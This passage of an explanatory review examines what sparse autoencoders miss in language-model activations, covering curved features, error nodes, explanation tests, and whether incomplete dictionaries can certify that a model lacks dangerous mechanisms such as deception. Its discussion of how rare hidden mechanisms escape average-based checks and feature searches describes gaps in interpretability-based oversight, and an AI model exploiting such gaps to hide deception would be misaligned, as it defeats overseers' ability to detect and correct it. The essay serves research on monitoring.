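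However, the floor is an extrapolation, and small differences in the measurements can change it a lot. Suppose that dictionaries of 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 features leave 30%, 26% and 23% of the variance unexplained. The first fourfold increase in size reduces the unexplained variance by 4 percentage points, and the second reduces it by 3. If each further fourfold increase achieves three quarters of the previous reduction, the unexplained variance levels off at 14%. But if the third dictionary leaves about 22.5% instead of 23%, a curve with no floor fits just as well.

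The curve also depends on how the autoencoders were trained. If larger dictionaries are undertrained, or if more of their features die, the error can level off even when the activations contain only sparse features. A fitted floor is therefore a reason to look for structure that dictionaries cannot capture, but it does not prove that such structure exists.

### Curved and multidimensional features

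The residual may contain features that need more than one direction. In earlier work, Engels and others found that some language models represent cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, as points around a circle. A single direction can represent how much of something is present, but a position on a circle needs more than one.

A sparse sum can still reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using at most two of four directions (up, down, left and right). But most points need two active features, and their strengths add up to 1.27 on average. A feature that points straight at the activation needs a strength of only 1, so adding more directions around the circle lowers the L1 penalty.

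If only one feature may be active at a time, the reconstruction is no longer exact. Eight evenly spaced directions leave about 5% of the squared length unexplained on average, and sixteen leave 1.3%. The number of directions needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Eight directions are enough to put every point on a circle within 22.5 degrees of one of them, but a sphere needs at least 27.

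In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, using a ReLU and an L1 penalty like the 2023 dictionaries. The training loss kept falling as they added features, and dozens of features fitted around the circle before the loss levelled off. In a language model, a common curved feature could therefore take up dictionary entries that would otherwise represent rarer features.

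To estimate how serious this could become, they simulated how an ideal autoencoder would divide its features among the properties in the data. One very common property was curved, and all the others were simple directions. When the benefit of covering the curve more finely declined slowly enough, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million different properties, because nearly all the other features covered the curved one. Curved properties could thus contribute to the residual indirectly, by causing the dictionary to leave out simple ones.

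But the autoencoders stopped dividing up the shape much earlier when the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. Michaud and colleagues think this may be their most important observation, because real features may vary in strength in the same way. They do not know whether actual dictionaries waste many features on dividing up shapes.

Some information may be dense but not curved. Gurnee notes that GPT-2 Small represents a token's position in the text using about 20 dimensions. Every token has a position, so reproducing it accurately could take around 20 active features per token, in addition to those that represent the token's meaning. The L1 penalty discourages this, so a dictionary may only roughly approximate the position.

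### Curvature and the floor in 2026

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether the shape of the activations could explain why some layers are harder to reconstruct. They analysed 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they estimated the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways nearby activations differ) and the curvature (how far the activations bend away from a flat surface).

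Curvature in the activations could account for some of the residual. A sum of *k* features can reach only points in a flat space of at most *k* dimensions. If the activations near some point bend away from that space, the sum leaves an error that grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point. A larger dictionary can cover the curved surface with smaller flat pieces, but it may need an enormous number of them.

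They first separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature on 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, each with between 4 and 16 intrinsic dimensions. They trained TopK autoencoders of five sizes on each surface, with 32 features active at a time. On surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with dictionary size, while curvature alone accounted for 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the largest dictionary's error, accounting for 51% of the variation compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, which makes sense because 32 active features are more than enough for 16 flat dimensions.

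In the Gemma models, curvature was the best single predictor of how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error. Geometry was also a better predictor than layer depth of the results for groups of layers left out of the fit. This is fairly strong evidence that how hard activations are to reconstruct depends on how they are arranged as well as on the autoencoder.

The evidence about the floor is thinner because only three layers in each model had dictionaries of enough different sizes to estimate one. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. If floors and geometry were unrelated, the three layers would fall into the predicted order in both models about once in 36 cases. Curvature and intrinsic dimension also rise and fall together in these models, so the six layers cannot show which one matters. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the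 floor would remain with an unlimited dictionary.

The measured curvature may not come from curved features, because the measurements describe all the activations at a layer together. Even if every true feature were a simple direction, nearby tokens could contain different combinations of features, and the method might register the changes between combinations as curvature. The result is consistent with models using curved features, but it does not identify any.

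### Error nodes

In circuit analysis, researchers trace a model's computation by drawing a graph. Its nodes are learned features at different layers, and its connections show how much each feature affects later features and the output. A graph built only from the reconstructions would describe a model that predicts worse than the real one, so researchers add an error node for each residual. Adding the residual x − x̂ to the reconstruction x̂ gives the original activation x exactly, so the model's output does not change.

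Bricken and colleagues used the same idea in 2023 when they ablated the Arabic-script feature but kept the residual in place. An error node also lets researchers measure the residual's influence. If the features raise a token's logit by 3 and the residual raises it by 1, a quarter of the effect passes through the error node. But unlike a learned feature, the node has no description. It combines everything the dictionary missed on that token.

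Small gaps at each layer of a deep model can add up. Suppose 20% of the influence on every feature comes from an error node in the previous layer. The share of influence that passes only through learned features is then 80% after one layer, 64% after two and 51% after three. After three layers, almost half of the influence on the output would pass through at least one error node, even though learned features account for 80% of the influence at each layer.

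*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a later method from Anthropic, builds graphs like this for individual prompts. Its features reproduce the output of MLP blocks. Its error nodes have no incoming connections, so researchers who trace an influence back to one can't trace it any further.

Engels and colleagues tried to extend such explanations by predicting one layer's residual from reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. For a dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they used reconstructions of the attention output, the MLP output and the previous layer's residual stream. Each predicted between 6% and 10% of the residual, and between 4% and 14% of its nonlinear part. Researchers could connect that much of an error node to features they already have, but the remaining 90% or more would still enter the graph unexplained.

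## Whether the residual undermines the claims of understanding

A residual that nobody can trace is a serious obstacle to explaining a whole layer, but it hardly matters for showing that a readable feature exists. The 2023 results led to both kinds of claim, some from the researchers and some from people who had only heard about the work.

### From one readable feature to a complete list

| Claim | Who made it in 2023 | Effect of the residual |
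|---|---|---|
| Some learned features are readable and affect the output | Bricken and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues | Almost none |
| The typical learned feature is readable | Bricken and colleagues | Little, because the claim is about the dictionary |
| The features carry most of a layer's effect on prediction | Bricken and colleagues, with reservations | Sets an upper limit on the share |
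| Researchers understand the layer | Neither group | Contradicts the claim |
| A complete list of features could rule out dangerous behaviour | Neither group, though some researchers hoped for it | Means that the list is incomplete |

Bricken and colleagues say their paper's most important claim is that dictionary learning can extract features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". They support it with a handful of detailed cases, which they call an existence proof. One is a feature for Hebrew script. They found no Hebrew among the neurons' strongest examples, but the dictionary for their second model had a matching feature, with a correlation of 0.92. Such a case is no weaker if the dictionary is missing other features.

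The residual also does little to undermine the claim about the typical feature, because that claim concerns what the dictionary contains. The shuffled-weight controls are a bigger threat to it. But the high readability ratings and the 94.5% of loss recovered do not together show that nearly the whole layer has a readable account, because they come from different dictionaries. Adam Jermyn rated features from A/1, while the 94.5% figure belongs to the much larger A/5, and no one has shown that A/5's features are as readable as A/1's.

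Bricken and colleagues were cautious about how much of the layer the features explain. They called this "the question we're least able to answer" and advised readers to take their percentages "with a significant grain of salt". They did not believe that their features were completely monosemantic, since some ambiguity might be hidden in weak activations. In the introduction, they claimed only that the features explain "a non-trivial portion of the MLP layer".

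Neither group said that it understood a layer. Cunningham and colleagues used the strongest wording, writing in their abstract that their work indicates that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models". Taken literally, that would mean separating all the overlapping features, and their own substitution test showed that the dictionaries had not done so. The next sentence more modestly offers the method as a possible foundation for later work.

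When Anthropic announced the Bricken paper, it made the bolder forecast that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". This would be about right if the residual consisted of ordinary features that a larger dictionary could learn. If part of it is dense or curved, researchers also need a better idea of what they are looking for. In a July 2024 Anthropic research update, Chris Olah, a co-author of the Bricken paper, listed five further hurdles and put understanding the network after all five. He was still optimistic, partly because researchers could now work on these problems in parallel, whereas superposition had held up all the work that depended on solving it.

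### The claim made to Parliament

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a much stronger claim. It said that advocates of AI safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, traces the quotation to a 2023 briefing for the US president and a later statement to the UK Parliament.

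Andreessen Horowitz made the statement to Parliament in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. The firm also argued there that open models help academic research and that overbearing regulation would weaken the West against China. The sentence about black boxes supported this case, because a regulator has less reason to demand safeguards if developers can already see why their models behave as they do.

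Researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and later conceded that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement to the president, said he had not proofread it and called the sentence "clearly incorrect".

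In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper, an AI researcher posting as scasper, thought Anthropic's publicity was partly responsible for the misconception. Cody Rushing objected in the comments that Anthropic's team had been clear that interpretability was far from solved, and Nanda agreed that the fault lay with the firm. Casper accepted that the team had described the remaining work well, but he still expected headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to encourage the misconception.

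Andreessen Horowitz did not say which advancements it meant, so the connection with sparse autoencoders is an inference. If it did mean them, the 2023 papers do not support its claim. Each of their dictionaries covered a single layer of a model with at most 410 million parameters, and "Towards Monosemanticity", the more detailed paper, reports that it was unclear how much of one layer its features explained. Casper's complaint is more persuasive as a point about publicity, because a policymaker is more likely to see a headline than a caveat halfway through a long technical paper.

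### Reconstructed but unexplained

Even a perfect loss-recovered score would not show that people understood a layer, because the substitution also includes features that nobody can explain. Bricken and colleagues proposed a stricter version of the test, which would use feature strengths predicted from written explanations, but did not run it.

Paulo and Belrose tried something close to it in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). They used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but takes the input of an MLP block and approximates the block's output as a sparse sum of learned directions. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature. They then used the explanations to predict how strongly each feature should be active, replaced the real strengths with the predictions, and ran the model with the modified transcoder. The model's loss rose almost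 as much as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros.

The explanations therefore preserved very little of what the block contributed to prediction. This can happen even with explanations that seem good. Suppose a transcoder has 10,000 features, of which 20 are active on a given token. The explanations correctly identify all 20, but they also wrongly predict activity for 1% of the others. This adds about 100 false features, which dominate the sum.

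Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions with quantile normalization, which gives predicted strengths the same distribution as the real ones. Since real strengths are mostly zero, this removes many false activations. But if the predictions in the example were equally confident about all 120 features, keeping 20 features would retain only three or four correct ones on average.

The result doesn't show that the features are meaningless. The explanations may be too vague, or the language model may be bad at predicting activations from them. A person who has looked through hundreds of examples may also understand a feature better than a short description can convey. The test also requires thousands of predictions to be right at once, whereas a claim about the Arabic feature requires only one good explanation.

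Understanding a layer means understanding many features together, so the residual gives only a lower limit on what remains unexplained. Suppose that a dictionary recovered 79% of a layer's contribution and that substituting predictions from explanations recovered 10%. Of the shortfall, 21 percentage points would be the residual, and the other 69 would come from features that the dictionary had reconstructed but nobody had adequately explained. These numbers are invented, since no one has run the test on A/1.

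Bricken and colleagues also considered testing features one at a time, measuring how much each feature lowers the loss and how much of that benefit its explanation preserves. They warned that this approach has significant conceptual problems. One difficulty is that the benefits of separate features may not add up. If either of two features is enough to make the model predict Arabic, ablating one may raise the loss by 0.1 nats and ablating both may raise it by 2. The separate effects would then total 0.2 nats, a tenth of what the pair contributes.

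### What an average can hide

A low average loss can also conceal a complete failure on rare text. Suppose that a model has a mechanism that matters on only one token in a million, and that the dictionary misses it entirely. On that token, substitution raises the loss by 5 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 148. A prediction made with 74% confidence would fall to 0.5%. The effect on the mean loss is

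5 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 0.000005 nats.

A typical increase from substitution, say 0.2 nats, is 40,000 times as large. The 2026 comparison used 17,600 predictions for the Pythia models, and an evaluation of that size would have less than a 2% chance of including any of the affected tokens.

Using more text does not help much if researchers look only at the average. Suppose the change in loss has a standard deviation of 1 nat from token to token. With 10 million independent tokens, the uncertainty in the mean is about 0.0003 nats. That is about 60 times the effect, so the average would not reveal the ten or so affected tokens in the data.

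Looking at the worst tokens instead of the mean would help, and so would testing on text chosen to trigger the mechanism. If every token in the test triggered it, the mean would show the full 5 nats. But to choose such text, researchers would first have to suspect that the mechanism existed, and they would not know how to trigger a hidden or unforeseen behaviour.

Dictionaries that do well on average can find rare behaviour as well as common behaviour. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In one of their larger dictionaries, a sequence of features appeared to have memorised part of a legal disclaimer found in many software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". Bricken and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find anything so narrow in a model with only 512 neurons.

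However, memorisation of this kind was visible only in dictionaries with relatively many features. A researcher who stopped at a smaller one would have had little reason to suspect it from the loss alone. The disclaimer is also a favourable case, because it probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

### What a partial map can support

Many useful experiments don't need a complete dictionary, because researchers can change a few features and leave the rest of the activation alone. To ablate a feature, Cunningham and colleagues moved the activation along the feature's direction only until the feature was no longer active. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses dictionaries of about 32,000 features to remove selected features from GPT-2 and Llama models, and likewise leaves the unexplained residual in place.

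Error nodes let researchers trace the effects of many features at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this with 26 dictionaries, one for the residual stream after each layer, with 425,984 features in total. It calculates each dictionary's residual on the original text and then holds it fixed.

It then compares the original text with an altered version. Only features whose strengths differ between the two can receive a score for their influence on the output. This leaves between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example, or about 3% to 7% of the total, which makes the search much easier. But the fixed residual cannot receive a score, so if some of the difference between the two texts lies in the residual, the circuit will leave it out.

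Positive results from a partial dictionary are stronger evidence than negative ones. Suppose a model's preference for one name over another depends on two signals. One is in a learned feature and raises the correct name's logit by 2, and the other is in the residual and raises it by 3. Ablating the learned feature lowers the logit by 2, which is good evidence that the feature matters. But if the dictionary had missed both signals, ablating its features would have had no effect, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model does not represent the name.

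Incomplete dictionaries can also lead to discoveries. Bricken and colleagues found some of their most interesting patterns in their smallest dictionary, which had only one feature per neuron. In these patterns, one feature makes certain tokens more likely, and when the model writes one of those tokens, that token activates another feature at the next step. The researchers compared these patterns to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

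In the simplest case, a base64 feature raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg", which activate the same feature again. Variable names such as "ARRAY_MAX_VALUE" involve two features, one for the capitalized words and one for the underscores. Tamil characters usually take two tokens. The first gives roughly the Unicode block and the second gives the character within it, so the model alternates between a feature for each. A system of four features produces simple HTML.

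Researchers can check each of these links between features by seeing which tokens one feature promotes and whether those tokens activate the next. Neither check depends on what the dictionary has missed. The map is still incomplete. The HTML system, for example, does not describe what happens after the model writes "href", which begins a hyperlink. Larger dictionaries show more complicated systems in the same places.

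Researchers can partly understand a model without a sparse dictionary. If Anyone Builds It describes a 2024 demonstration in which the research lab Transluce used written summaries of the text that most strongly activated particular places inside Llama 3.1 8B. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, the model chose 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing the activations for dates and Bible verses made the model answer correctly. The demonstration is good evidence that researchers can correct an error without understanding most of the model. It also means that a successful intervention with sparse features does not show that the intervention needed them.

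### Enumerative safety

A partial dictionary is much less useful for showing that a feature is absent. Enumerative safety is the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features, check for dangerous ones, such as a feature for deceiving users, and conclude that the model cannot behave in those ways if they find none. *Toy Models of Superposition* presented this idea in 2022 as a reason to want a complete set of features. The 2023 papers did not claim to have achieved enumerative safety. Anthropic wrote that certifying a model as truly safe was hard and hoped that features would eventually help people monitor and steer models, which does not require a complete list.

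Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Casper's post that testing for deception in this way would probably require much harder technology and far more precise results. He doubted that it would otherwise provide more than "a bit or two of evidence". One bit of evidence against a dangerous mechanism halves the odds that it exists, and two bits quarter them.

You can calculate how complete the dictionary would have to be. Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, or odds of 1 to 9. A search through the dictionary finds the mechanism with probability *q* if it exists, and finds nothing if it doesn't. An empty search then multiplies the odds by 1 − *q*.

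Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a search of its dictionary would find such a mechanism with probability *q*. If *q* is 50%, finding nothing provides one bit of evidence against the mechanism and lowers the probability to 5.3%. Two bits require a *q* of 75%. The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for about 60% of the London boroughs that the model could name. If it were equally good at finding dangerous mechanisms, finding nothing would provide 1.3 bits and lower the probability from 10% to 4.3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a search that finds more than 99% of such mechanisms.

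Even the 60% may be too high, because London boroughs are probably more common in training text than a model's plans to deceive its users. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. He reasoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so the model might have at least a hundred times as many features, most of them much rarer. He thought features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough, and compared them to dark matter.

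This is a rough argument, because a model could store facts about coffee shops in combinations of broader features instead of giving each shop its own feature. That would make a complete list shorter but less useful. If a harmful behaviour can arise from a combination of harmless-looking features, researchers will not find it by reading the features one at a time. Bricken and colleagues raised the related possibility that a model trained with reinforcement learning could develop groups of features that work together through the tokens it writes, whereas the systems they compared to automata were by-products of learning to predict text.

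A correctly named feature can also miss the behaviour it is supposed to detect. To measure how often this happens, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short pieces of text for each of four concepts, then checked whether the matching feature was active. They concluded that their loose descriptions did not fit the features perfectly, and found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the search did not find enough examples to check. It would be even harder to measure how often a feature for a rare form of deception misses, because nobody has a large collection of genuine examples.

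Supporters can reply that no single search has to settle the matter. If two dictionaries each had an independent 60% chance of finding the mechanism if it existed, finding it in neither would lower the probability that it exists from 10% to 1.7%. Tests of the model's behaviour could lower it further. But two dictionaries trained in the same way are likely to miss the same rare features, so the second would provide less evidence than this calculation suggests.

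### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less hopeful about sparse autoencoders after testing them on practical tasks. In March 2025 the team reported that detectors built on learned features were worse at identifying harmful intent in users' requests than a simple linear probe, a weighted sum trained on the whole activation. The gap mattered most for kinds of requests that were not in the training data, where the team had hoped meaningful features would help. The team decided to put less effort into fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

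The residual may be part of the reason. A linear probe can use everything in the activation, while a detector based on learned features cannot use what the dictionary missed. But splitting could have a similar effect, because harmful intent may be divided among more features than a small detector can use. The result is strong evidence against using these dictionaries when a simpler method already works. It is weaker evidence against using them to find something researchers did not know to look for, since a linear probe needs labelled examples of its target. The team had also hoped for a crisp and complete description of the model, and it still thought the dictionaries were promising for finding the unexpected.

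Anthropic kept working with learned features, and its 2025 circuit-tracing graphs include error nodes for what the features don't capture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". According to If Anyone Builds It, he also acknowledged in 2025 how little the field understands about current models.

Lee Sharkey, who supervised the Cunningham paper, and Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the Bricken paper, later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with others (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). According to Shi and colleagues, the problems it covers include the limits of sparse dictionary learning. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. For a claim near the top,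 researchers must change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues conclude that learned features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

Casper wanted evidence that sparse autoencoders are more useful than the alternatives. When Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, he judged that the paper had fulfilled three of the ten predictions he had made about it. It had identified features related to safety, but it had not found and removed a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. He proposed choosing a set of edits in advance and comparing sparse autoencoders with other ways of making the same edits. One commenter replied that showing the method works on a large model was valuable in itself, because independent researchers could not run that experiment. That is a fair defence of the paper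 as science, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are more useful than other methods.

The strongest scepticism comes from If Anyone Builds It, which supports interpretability research but guesses that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Its standard is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, because IBM's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Guaranteeing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism might require that level of understanding, but finding a base64 feature or correcting an arithmetic answer requires far less.
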